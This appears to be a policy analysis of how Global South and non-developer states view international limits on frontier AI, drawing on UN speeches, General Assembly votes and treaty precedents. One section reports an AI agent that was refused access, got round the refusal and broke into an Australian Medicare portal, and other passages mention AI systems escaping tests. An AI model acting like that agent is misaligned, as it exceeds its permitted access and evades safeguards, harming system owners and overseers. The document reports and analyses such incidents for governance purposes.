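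Cai and Guan expect these countries to coordinate loosely on particular issues, such as affordable computing power, open models and data in local languages, rather than form a single bloc. These issues all concern access or capacity, not thresholds. An estimator who knows nothing about Malawi's position can use its type to guess what it will request, but should still use its interests to estimate how it would vote on Limit A.

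### Where the evidence can mislead

Many UN speeches are meant for voters and investors at home. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, promised limited liability for companies that operate AI agents, along with tax incentives, which is closer to an investment pitch than a negotiating position. The Bangladeshi prime minister's party published his speech on its website, and Jahangir and Hendrix link to that copy. The coder can trust a position more if the government repeats it in a written submission or a closed negotiation, where there is no such audience.

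Machine transcripts are another source of error. The clearest statement for looser limits in the sample is Milei's, and Jahangir and Hendrix took his words from a machine transcript. The UN warns that these transcripts are not official records. In the transcript of the UN's *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, from the last afternoon in Geneva, a panellist appears to argue that regulation "should now be technology-based". The rest of the passage is about basing rules on risk, so the speaker probably said "not" instead of "now". This is harder to check because the UN has since cut 25 minutes from the recording, and parts of it no longer match the transcript. Before coding a statement as tighter or looser on the basis of one transcribed sentence, a coder should listen to the recording or find the written speech.

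The September speeches followed a summer in which AI systems escaped from tests, so some of the alarm may fade. The Geneva meeting ended days before the break-in at Hugging Face, which allows a rough comparison with what governments said before the incidents. Developing countries asked for much the same things in both months: capacity, access and a role in setting the rules. The incidents seem to have changed what the leaders of Norway and Finland were willing to propose more than what Bangladesh or DR Congo requested.

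Later statements help show whether the concern lasts. On 9 October, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters that the AI Act is sufficient to address risks from rogue AI systems, less than three weeks after the Commission's president had signed the call for new international measures. The two positions are compatible, since the Act covers the European market and the call was global, but they do not suggest much urgency. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* included her remark in a report on an open letter from around 400 scientists in 34 countries, published on 13 October. The scientists' signatures do not amount to endorsement by their governments. The next Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, will be a better test of whether governments are still concerned.

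Misreading silence distorts a count of these speeches the most, because only three of the ten lean either way. Someone who reads the seven "neither" speeches as consent to stricter limits will report that eight governments in ten want tighter thresholds, while someone who reads them as resistance will report that nine in ten want looser ones.

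## Judging the claim that extinction warnings distract from present harms

Some critics think warnings of catastrophe, such as the one Dario Amodei gave the Security Council, distract from the harm AI is already doing. If enough delegates agree with these critics, wider participation could make catastrophic thresholds a lower priority, even if no government votes to loosen one.

### The claim at its strongest

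Diplomatic attention, research money and expert time are all limited. A small foreign ministry may have two officials who cover AI, and if they spend an afternoon on superintelligence, they can't spend it on the pay of workers who label training data. Singh and Vale argue in *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South* that people in rich countries largely set the agenda, and so decide which problems get the limited funding. Some risks also attract more interest because they are sudden and easy to picture, unlike the slow build-up of electronic waste in poor countries.

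On this view, the warnings also help the companies that issue them by shifting attention from the products they sell now to what future models might do, a subject on which the companies are the leading experts. Labour abuse, surveillance, bias and lost livelihoods then go unaddressed.

Singh and Vale wrote from universities in Edinburgh and Leiden, and *Big bang, low bar* recounts a similar complaint by the editors of *Nature*. But organisations that speak for the Global South hold much the same view. The Global South Alliance, a civil society coalition, told the UN in April 2026 that its Global Dialogue should move beyond a narrow focus on AI safety and deal with harms people already suffer. A second coalition, the Global Digital Justice Forum, complains in *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) that a pro-industry approach dominates debates on safety. Derechos Digitales, a Latin American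 digital rights group, publishes both submissions on its website.

Liz Orembo, who sits on the committee developing Kenya's AI policy, makes a narrower case in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026). She separates the dangers of a model's abilities from the dangers of its deployment. A model can pass every frontier safety test and still mistranslate a prescription in a language nobody tested. But she calls the worries about frontier models legitimate, and wants to add other kinds of testing without cutting back the present kind.

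Gwagwa and Mollema (2024), in *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, argue that what people regard as the worst case depends on their culture. They consider global rules skewed towards rich countries and their companies a more realistic worst case than rogue AI.

An estimator classifying such critics can ask whether an agenda that covered both present harms and catastrophe would satisfy them. It would satisfy Orembo, so her article is not evidence that wider participation would loosen thresholds.

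### African researchers who study catastrophe

Several African researchers think their governments pay too little attention to catastrophic risk. In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) describe six dangers. Critics of extinction warnings could easily list five of them too: economic decline, worse armed conflict, lasting authoritarian rule, manipulation and cultural subordination. The sixth is that developers lose control of an advanced system, which could lead to consequences as severe as human extinction. They argue that weak institutions and frequent conflict help explain why AI could harm these countries more.

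Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations*, propose keeping the companies' usual threshold for deaths and injuries in defining severe harm, but replacing the threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars in damage with a loss of 5% of a country's GDP. Damage of $200 billion would be about 6% of Britain's GDP and 150% of Kenya's. Under the 5% rule, severe harm starts at about $6.5 billion in Kenya and $40 million in São Tomé and Príncipe.

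This proposal shows how participation could tighten a threshold. A model that could do $10 billion of damage in Kenya would fall far short of OpenAI's economic definition of severe harm but easily meet the proposed 5% threshold. The rule has to count a 5% loss in any country, not just the developer's own, because 5% of American GDP is about $1.5 trillion, which is looser than the companies' present figure. The proposal would not by itself lower Limit A's trigger, which is an ability rather than an amount of damage, but it gives African negotiators a reason to ask that Limit A also cover attacks on poorly defended networks.

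Other work from the region treats the two kinds of risk together. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) divides the field into immediate and remote risks and covers both. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, call near-term and longer-term safety complementary because disinformation can weaken the democratic oversight that dangerous systems would need. In Asia, Chinese scientists helped write the IDAIS red lines.

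### Do the warnings change what people worry about?

The claim about distraction is easiest to test on individuals. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people. Three groups read five news headlines with short introductions, one group on AI's existential risks, one on its immediate risks and one on its benefits. A fourth group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the style the same across topics. Participants then rated how far AI could cause various outcomes, and in the later studies how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

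Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Ratings for immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, although the 0.12-point increase was not significant after correction for multiple tests. In every group of the third study, people rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

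In the second study, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result that supports the critics but narrowly missed significance after correction. The larger third study showed no such drop. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction, which seems fair.

These results may not apply to developing countries. Of the participants, 9,300 were American and 1,500 were British, and all came from one recruitment website. They had probably seen years of news about AI, so five more headlines would have little effect on their views. A first alarming story about AI might have a larger effect on someone in rural Kenya, either raising or lowering their concern about present harms. A Kenyan may also think of different present harms than an American does, such as the working conditions of data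 labellers rather than deepfakes.

In spring 2025, the Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In the median country, 34% were mainly concerned, 16% mainly excited and 42% equally both. Concern did not closely follow national income, since about half of adults in Brazil, the United States and Italy were mainly concerned. Awareness followed income more closely. About half of adults in the United States, Germany and Japan had heard a lot about AI, compared with 14% in India and 12% in Kenya.

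Opinions based on so little exposure could change quickly, and the survey came before the incidents of 2026. Its question was also about daily life, so a high score for excitement does not show that respondents oppose Limit A. Someone can be excited about a farming app and still object to a company training a model that breaks into networks.

### Do the warnings crowd out other subjects?

Voters can become more worried about extinction and present harms at the same time, but officials have limited time to divide between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, therefore treats the experiments as evidence against distraction only in individuals, and leaves open how extinction warnings affect institutional agendas, funding and expertise.

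Some evidence about agendas comes from Africa. Iluobe and Selvan read 35 speeches, press releases and statements issued by ten African governments and the African Union between 2023 and 2026. If extinction warnings were crowding out present harms there, some of these texts should dwell on extinction, but hardly any do. They are mostly about growth, which got a high rating for emphasis in nine of the ten countries. When governments mention risks, they usually mean disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity or lost jobs. Six of thirteen national strategies rate low on safety of any kind.

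So the hope of catching up economically draws these governments' attention away from present harms, and talk of extinction can hardly be to blame. Iluobe and Selvan also cite research showing that large technology companies influence which issues governments prioritize. That supports part of the critics' case, but African speeches are mostly optimistic rather than full of warnings of doom.

The AI summits are a second, rougher test of this claim. By the New Delhi summit, where India emphasised impact, the declaration no longer mentioned catastrophe, but it had also dropped the words "risk" and "harm". Surveillance and labour abuse did not replace catastrophe as topics.

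Neither check covers the budgets of foundations and research councils in rich countries, where distraction is most plausible. Singh and Vale give no figures for these, and a proper test would compare spending and staff time on each kind of risk before and after the warnings of 2023. Some spending would address both kinds. Ireri and colleagues want developers to test models under African conditions, such as unreliable electricity and a shortage of health workers. A test that catches a dangerous error in a clinic's AI tool protects patients now, and may also reveal a fault that could kill thousands. But Africa still had no dedicated AI safety institute to test for either kind of risk in September 2025, according to Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* (2025).

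### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. OpenAI had assigned it to research public spending on medicine as part of an internal evaluation. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based partly on emails tabled in parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read parts of internal program files, listed files and created a small test file. The agent lacked the safeguards that OpenAI's public models usually have.

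OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But the Australian government had not noticed the intrusion, and OpenAI took twelve weeks to report it, by email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public.

The incident did only a small present harm, but the agent's behaviour was a weaker version of what Limit A is meant to catch. The agent met a refusal, got round it and entered a government system without human help. The portal was old, so the break-in doesn't prove that the model could have attacked a well-defended network. But a more capable agent that got round refusals in the same way could do far more damage to a hospital or a power grid. For cyberattacks, then, present and catastrophic risks are the same problem at different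 scales, even for a state that builds no frontier models.

The two example limits would also have applied differently in this case. Limit B would not have helped, because nobody published any weights and no foreign user was involved. The agent reached Australia from inside the developer's own operations. Limit A covers internal use, and would have applied if tests had already shown that the model could attack a defended network.

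In November, Australia's government accepted all the recommendations of a review of the incident. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that companies will have to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents. A new regulator will oversee security controls during development and deployment, evaluate models independently and impose penalties. Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile* reports that the review also proposed making it a criminal offence for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by its model. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

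This is close to Limit A, although no measure announced so far would make a developer stop until the regulator clears a model. A minor present harm led a government towards controls that would also restrain much more dangerous systems, which is the opposite of distraction. The prime minister's office learned of the breach about two days before Australia joined the Finnish and Norwegian call for mandatory testing, though the timing doesn't prove a connection.

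The overlap has limits. Testing whether a model can attack networks does not help a worker excluded by a credit-scoring system, or people under surveillance by their own police. An estimator should treat cyber risk as a concern the two camps share, but not assume the same for labour, bias or surveillance.

### Red lines based on rights

Civil society groups in the Global South do want strict limits, but define them differently. The Global South Alliance asks governments to agree on red lines around "applications and practices" that threaten human rights, democracy or the well-being of society, and to work out how moratoria would operate. The Global Digital Justice Forum wants binding standards to replace voluntary commitments, and a precautionary approach to development as well as deployment. It asks for mandatory risk assessments of high-risk systems in advance and audits after deployment.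 It also wants a ban on applications that are incompatible with human rights law, and a moratorium on buying and using high-risk systems until adequate safeguards exist. Because that moratorium is conditional, it is closer to a threshold than to a red line.

These demands cover more than capability thresholds do. A face-recognition system that police use to track protesters could cross such a red line even if it were simple enough for a student to build. The demands also apply to governments that use AI, whereas OpenAI's framework and Limit A restrict only developers.

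But neither coalition names a level of ability at which a developer must act. Suppose a company trains a model that meets Limit A's trigger and uses it only internally. There is no public application to ban and no government purchase. A precautionary rule might still apply, but only if "high-risk" includes undeployed models, and Global Digital Justice Forum does not define the term. Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance's *Joint statement* (2026) summarises the two coalitions' shared demands at the Geneva meeting, which concern resource extraction, the division of responsibilities between countries, corporate impunity, data governance and public computing power.

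The table estimates what would happen to Limit A if these groups had a real influence on its drafting.

| Part of stringency | What the coalitions want | Likely effect on Limit A |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger level | No trigger based on ability | Unchanged |
| Scope | Rules on harmful uses, by governments as well as companies | Wider, mainly after deployment |
| Required response | Assessment in advance, moratoria, bans | Unchanged for development, which A already stops; tighter for use |
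| Binding force | Binding standards and corporate liability | Tighter |
| Share of developers covered | Accountability along the whole supply chain, but different duties for different countries | Uncertain |

Whether the limit is binding matters most here because Limit A leaves that open. The last row could mean a tighter or a looser threshold. Both coalitions want "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle from climate negotiations under which richer countries accept heavier duties. If drafters applied it to Limit A, an Indian developer that reached the trigger might be exempt, even though its model would be just as dangerous.

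Governments and these groups sometimes want different things. Governments put capacity-building first in their submissions before Geneva, and some buy the surveillance tools that the coalitions would ban. Those governments might reject a treaty that contained both that ban and Limit A, so putting the two in separate agreements would protect A. The coalitions could also close the gap in their own proposal by stating that "high-risk" includes any model that meets A's trigger, whether or not anyone has deployed it.

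## Checking statements against recorded votes

A government can sign an appeal or give a speech without accepting or rejecting a fixed text, but in the UN General Assembly it sometimes has to vote on one. Each of the 193 members has one vote and none has a veto, so non-developer states can outvote the countries that build frontier AI. They have done so several times since 2023, mostly on AI in weapons. But the Assembly has never voted on a general capability threshold, so an estimator has to judge how much to infer about Limits A and B from votes on other subjects.

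Members usually vote twice, first in a committee to which they all belong and some weeks later in the full Assembly. The First Committee handles disarmament and the Second handles economic development. Attendance differs between the two votes, so comparisons across years should use the same stage. The two counts are easy to confuse. For example, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) labels one text a First Committee resolution but prints the Assembly's count of 118 in favour. The committee's count was 115, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*.

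### The votes since 2023

The counts in the table are from the full Assembly, except for the last row, which is from the Second Committee.

| Text | Proposed by | For–against–abstaining | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, December 2023 | Austria and others | 152–4–11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia | China, Israel, Türkiye and eight others |
| Autonomous weapons, December 2024 | Austria and others | 166–3–15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia | China, Estonia, Fiji, India, Iran, Israel, Latvia, Lithuania, Nicaragua, Poland, Romania, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye, Ukraine |
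| Autonomous weapons, December 2025 | Austria and others | 164–6–7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | Argentina, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye |
| AI in nuclear command, December 2025 | Mexico, with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta | 118–9–44 | Argentina, Burundi, Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United Kingdom, United States | 44 states |
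| Military AI in general, December 2025 | Netherlands and South Korea | 167–5–5 | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia |
| Members of the UN's scientific panel on AI, February 2026 | The Secretary-General | 117–2–2 | Paraguay, United States | Tunisia, Ukraine |
| Civilian AI governance, November 2026 | Russia, with Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea | 79–57–42 | United States, United Kingdom, Norway, Japan and others | Zambia and others |

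None of the resolutions on autonomous weapons prohibits a weapon. The first requested a report from the Secretary-General. The second set up informal consultations. It did not order treaty talks because a few states, notably the United States, vigorously opposed them, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024). In the third, the Assembly encouraged further work on a possible agreement "with a view to future negotiations", as the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* reports. By the end of October 2026, 163 states had backed a fourth text, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The number was 156 at the committee stage a year earlier.

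The nuclear resolution uses stronger language. The Assembly demanded that humans keep control of the systems that command nuclear weapons, including any that use AI, until states have eliminated the weapons. SinEmbargo's *La ONU respalda iniciativa de México* (2025) reported the Mexican foreign ministry's argument that AI raises the risk of accidental detonations and of decisions that no human has authorised. The resolution sets a red line on a use of AI, and it applies to simple programs as well as frontier models.

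UN members voted on the 40 people named to the scientific panel, which will summarise research on AI's opportunities and risks each year but cannot set limits. The American delegate called the panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate and competence", and Ukraine abstained because one of the 40 is Russian, according to Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). Only 121 members voted, so the 117 in favour are 97% of the votes but 61% of the membership.

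### Working out who was in favour

How each group of states voted matters more than the total when estimating the effect of wider participation. The 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons is the easiest to break down because the UN named every state that opposed it or abstained. The United States and China count here as the developer states.

| Group | For | Against | Abstained | Share of votes in favour |
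|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-developer states | 164 | 5 | 6 | 164 ÷ 175 = 94% |
| Developer states | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 ÷ 2 = 0% |
| Nuclear-armed states | At most 4 | 4 | 1 | At most 4 ÷ 9 = 44% |

The last group, which overlaps with the other two, consists of the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Four of these voted against and China abstained. The other four were on neither list, so they either voted in favour or did not vote. If France and Britain were counted as developer states, because of Mistral and Google DeepMind, the first figure would still be 94%.

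Sixteen members did not vote. Counting them as not supporting the text lowers the share of non-developer states in favour to 164 ÷ 191, or 86%. An analyst can defend either denominator but has to use the same one for every resolution.

Only about 70% of the votes cast by non-developer states favoured the resolution on nuclear command, mainly because 44 countries abstained. This resolution also made the strongest demand. Alliances with nuclear powers may explain the abstentions just as well as the demand does, so the vote doesn't establish that support falls once a resolution requires something. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, describes a divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

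### The exceptions

India voted against the first resolution on autonomous weapons, abstained on the second, and was not listed as doing either on the third. It has two nuclear-armed rivals as neighbours and builds its own weapons. It has also preferred the weapons talks in Geneva, which work by consensus. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reported that those talks ended in November 2026 with an agreement to keep talking until 2028. India's resistance therefore does not show that it would oppose a civilian threshold, but it fits the prediction, based on India's interests, that a state hoping to build a technology will be wary of limits on it.

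Other non-developer states also withheld support when they had an interest in autonomous weapons. Six of the fifteen that abstained in 2024 were eastern European countries close to Russia (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine), where a government might want autonomous drones for its own defence. Türkiye, a major exporter of drones, abstained three times. Five of the six votes against the 2025 text came from countries without a frontier developer, including Russia and Israel. Whether a state hosts a frontier developer is therefore a poor guide to its vote when the limit would restrain the state itself.

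The voting record in the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) shows that Argentina voted for the 2024 resolution. It abstained a year later, and it also voted against the nuclear text. These votes make President Milei's hostility to regulating AI in advance look like a settled position rather than a pitch to investors. Burundi's stake in AI can't explain its votes against all three of the December 2025 texts.

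A vote against a text doesn't always mean opposition to its content. The United States, Britain and France promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but still voted against Mexico's resolution. They may have disliked its reference to eliminating nuclear weapons, or the precedent of the Assembly making demands about how they command theirs. It would be wrong to conclude from their votes that they want machines to control nuclear weapons. Analysts can guard against this mistake by looking for a government's explanation of its vote or an earlier promise on the same point.

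### What the Assembly adopted without a vote

The Assembly's main resolutions on civilian AI passed by consensus until 2026. In March 2024 it adopted an American text on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, its first resolution on the subject, as China News Service reported in *联合国大会通过首个有关人工智能的决议*. That July it adopted a Chinese text on helping developing countries build capacity to use AI. Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Adopts Resolution on Closing Gap in Access to Artificial Intelligence* notes that both texts warned of AI's dangers, promoted its benefits and dealt only with civilian uses. In August 2025 the Assembly created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue.

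None of the three resolutions sets a capability level at which a developer must act. The American text comes closest to a prohibition, calling on states to stop using AI systems that they cannot operate in line with human rights law. This provision covers use, so it would not apply to a model that a company keeps for its own research. None of the texts provides penalties. When no government objects to a text, the record doesn't show which governments would have accepted a stronger one, so a coder should not count these resolutions as votes against thresholds.

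Consensus can also hide disagreement until a decision is needed. The Assembly set up the panel without a vote, but six months later the United States insisted on a recorded vote on the panel's members. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted the call for a vote, according to the United Nations.

### The vote on civilian AI

In November 2026 the Second Committee voted on a Russian draft resolution about the panel and the Global Dialogue. Its sponsors wanted developing countries to have wider access to AI and warned against a few companies and states monopolising the technology, as Vedomosti reported in *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026). The draft excludes military uses. Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Iran and Qatar voted for it, according to Nakanune's *Комитет ООН поддержал российскую резолюцию по регулированию ИИ* (2026). The full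 Assembly is due to consider it in December.

Only 79 of the 178 votes cast, or 44%, were in favour, so the near-unanimity on autonomous weapons did not carry over to civilian AI. The reasons governments gave had little to do with how dangerous AI is. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the United States objected that the text favoured particular technologies, while Ireland complained on behalf of the EU that the text was meant to influence a separate UN process. Canada said its objections, which Australia and New Zealand shared, were mainly procedural. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured funding for poor countries to take part properly in the next Global Dialogue.

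Norway voted against the Russian text two months after its prime minister launched the appeal for mandatory testing of frontier models. The vote was consistent with the appeal, because the Russian text did not include mandatory testing. But someone who counted votes for "AI governance" as votes for safety would mistakenly class Norway as opposing safety and Russia as supporting it, even though Russia opposed all three of the December 2025 texts on military AI.

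EconoTimes reports 47 abstentions, while the Russian outlets report 42. EconoTimes also reports 47 abstentions for a trade resolution that the committee approved at the same session, so it probably repeated the figure from one vote for the other by mistake. Vedomosti contrasts the 79 votes with the 140 states that supported China's resolution in 2024. Those 140 states co-sponsored a text that passed without a vote, so the comparison does not show a collapse in support.

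### Why the weapons votes overstate support for Limits A and B

Most governments can vote for human control of nuclear weapons without having to do anything themselves. Only the nine countries with nuclear weapons could fulfil the demand in Mexico's text, and six of them voted against it. At most three of the 118 states in favour would therefore have had to check or change anything of their own.

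Limit A has some of the same appeal for a non-developer state, which has no frontier training to pause. But it would have a drawback that these resolutions lack, because a delay in California also delays the models that people in Norway or Malawi might later use. It could also be binding, whereas Assembly resolutions of this kind are only recommendations. A government that recommends restraint may hesitate to accept inspections and penalties, or to anger a country that supplies its technology.

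The weapons texts also address a different subject from catastrophic AI thresholds. Officials can oppose a machine that chooses whom to kill without having any view on a company's unreleased software. The texts concern what armies may do with AI, however capable it is, and complying with them wouldn't require anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities before training it further.

The weapons votes are hardly evidence about Limit B, because none of those texts restricts the publication of weights or foreigners' use of civilian models. The Russian text is slightly more relevant, because the 79 states that voted for wider access and against monopoly would find it hard to defend licences for foreign users. Some of them, though, may have cared more about the UN's role than about access.

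After the Geneva meeting, the example estimator put the chance that giving non-developer states more say weakens language on catastrophe at 57%. She might judge that support as high as 94% was 75% likely if wider say does weaken the language and 90% likely if it doesn't. Her estimate would then fall to 52%. A larger drop would be hard to justify, because a government could vote for every weapons text and still prefer a mild declaration on civilian AI. The Russian text barely changes her estimate, because its sponsors set out to write about access.

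Non-developer states have voted only once on anything like a general threshold, when EU governments approved the AI Act, which includes a computing threshold. That vote took place outside the UN and covered the whole law, most of which concerns other matters.

### Pakistan on nuclear weapons and civilian AI

Pakistan's statement to the Security Council on 24 November 2026 shows why an estimator should separate military and civilian positions. Its ambassador, Syed Haider Shah, said that decisions to use nuclear weapons must remain under human control. He added that AI systems "must never be used to target nuclear command, control and communications systems", Anews reported. In the same statement he called for every UN member, including developing countries, to take part in the "democratic, inclusive and equitable development" of new technologies.

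The first two demands are red lines. The third is a claim to a share in the technology, and it matches Pakistan's warning in September that pacing AI must not become gatekeeping. Pakistan had already combined such demands in September 2025, when its defence minister called for a ban on military applications without meaningful human control and said in the same speech that AI must not become a "technological monopoly", according to Dawn. He also recalled that autonomous munitions had featured in the fighting with India that May. Pakistan's interests explain both positions. It is strict about weapons that a rival might use against it and wary of rules that might keep it from civilian technology.

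Pakistan's November statement does not imply support for Limit A, though a coder who had only that statement might mark Pakistan as "tighter" and expect such support. Pakistan's rule on nuclear decisions would let a company train any model, provided that no model made the decision to launch. Its rule on targeting command systems is closer to Limit A, which is triggered by the ability to break into the world's best-defended networks, including those systems. But Pakistan would forbid the attack, while Limit A would stop the developer before anyone had a model capable of it. Negotiators seeking Pakistan's support for Limit A could start from that overlap, and would probably do better to leave Limit B out of the proposal.

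## Weighing offers of benefits in return for support of limits

Pakistan asks for limits on military AI and for a share in civilian technology, but it has not made either request a condition of the other. In a bargain, a state would accept a limit, or help to enforce it, in return for money, computing power, training or access to models. If such bargains work, an estimate based only on what governments want today will understate how strict a text they might accept.

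The idea predates the current fears about cyberattacks. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposed an international body that would buy or build advanced AI and distribute it to countries that could not afford to develop it. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) sorts the possible benefits into three kinds: resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and a share of the financial proceeds. It suggests that frontier states could make any of these conditional on joining a safety agreement.

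### Which limit needs a bargain

Limit A places little burden on most non-developer states, so nobody should have to pay Malawi to accept it. India, which hopes to host a frontier developer, could ask for compensation or an exemption. Money could also help A more modestly if spent on training testers in countries such as Costa Rica, which wants more say in who certifies models as safe.

Limit B is the one that needs a bargain, because it takes something away from foreign users. The United States can require licences without anyone's consent, as it did with Anthropic's models in June, but it can't easily stop a data centre abroad from reselling access or hosting weights that B forbids anyone to publish. It would therefore offer benefits mostly in return for help with enforcement.

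What a state could withhold affects whether it gets paid for its support. Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates could refuse to police their large data centres, while Malawi has little to withhold except its vote. An analyst should therefore list what each state could withhold before estimating what it will be offered. A common mistake is to assume that the states that lose most will receive most, which leads analysts to forecast large payments to countries whose refusal would change nothing.

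### Peaceful nuclear technology

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and accepted inspections. Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. The nuclear powers also promised to negotiate disarmament.

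Recipients got part of what they expected. The International Atomic Energy Agency has helped many poor countries use nuclear techniques in cancer treatment, farming and water management, though this work depends heavily on voluntary contributions. But the most sensitive equipment soon became harder to get. In 1974 India, which had not joined the treaty, tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its guidelines, published in 1978, called for restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology, which can produce material for reactors or bombs. In 1992 the group began to require inspection of all a buyer's nuclear activities as a condition of major exports.

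The buyers had no part in writing the Nuclear Suppliers Group's export rules, and many developing countries complained that the rules broke the promise in Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 2008 the group exempted India, which still had not joined the treaty, giving it much of the access promised to countries that had given up nuclear weapons.

Controls became stricter mainly because suppliers acted on their own. The inspection agency introduced a stronger inspection agreement in 1997, but acceptance was voluntary, and Brazil and Egypt are among the countries that have long refused it. So signing the original bargain was a poor predictor of whether a state would accept the next set of controls. Limit B is so similar to the supplier rules that diplomats are bound to compare the two, and they may find a promise of "access for peaceful purposes" less convincing than it was in 1970.

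### The ozone fund

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the most encouraging precedent. It originally required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs, the refrigerant and aerosol gases that destroy the ozone layer, by the end of the 1990s. Developing countries had ten more years, but China and India stayed out because substitutes would make refrigerators more expensive.

In 1990 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to create a Multilateral Fund, financed by rich countries, to pay the "agreed incremental costs" of switching away from CFCs. If a factory could make a refrigerator for $100 with CFCs and $110 without them, the fund would cover the extra $10. Rich and developing countries have seven seats each on its executive committee, and a proposal needs a majority of both groups to pass a vote. The first three-year budget was $160 million, with another $80 million if China and India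 joined, which both had done by 1992. Over its first thirty years the fund received a little over $4 billion.

The limits became much stricter. At the 1990 meeting the parties replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out by 2000, and two years later they moved the date for rich countries to 1996. Developing countries followed in 2010. In 2016 the parties extended the protocol to HFCs, which had replaced CFCs but warm the climate, and the fund also helps pay for that change.

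Money was only one reason countries joined the Montreal Protocol. Evidence also showed that ozone loss was getting worse, chemical companies developed substitutes, and the protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed outside. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes a similar penalty for AI, in which states certified as meeting international standards would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states.

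There is no perfect substitute for a model restricted by limit B. The closest is a model without the dangerous ability, such as the public version of Astra. If a hospital in Lilongwe could use that version without a licence, the incremental cost of B would be small and a fund could plausibly cover it. If B prevented the hospital from using any version of the model, the cost would be much larger and harder to calculate.

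### Pathogens and vaccines

Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 that depends on another bargain. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of pathogens that could cause a pandemic, and in return they would get vaccines, tests and treatments. Participating manufacturers are to make 20% of their production available to the WHO during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation.

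The members left the details to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing. They still have not finished it, so the bargain has delivered nothing yet. States cannot sign or ratify the agreement until members finish the annex, according to a WHO statement in Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026).

The main dispute is over whether the promise of benefits can be enforced. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes rival designs that the African Group and the European Union presented in July. Both include legally binding contracts, but they differ on who would hold the data and when a user would start to owe something in return. More than 80 states had submitted draft contracts the previous December. Some negotiators want complete standard contracts in the annex, while others want only minimum requirements, which would leave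 the WHO to negotiate with each manufacturer.

Rich countries also want users to be able to read genetic sequences anonymously, as Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports. If nobody knows which company used a sequence, nobody can ask that company for vaccines. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) says that several delegations saw no reason to hurry, given the stakes.

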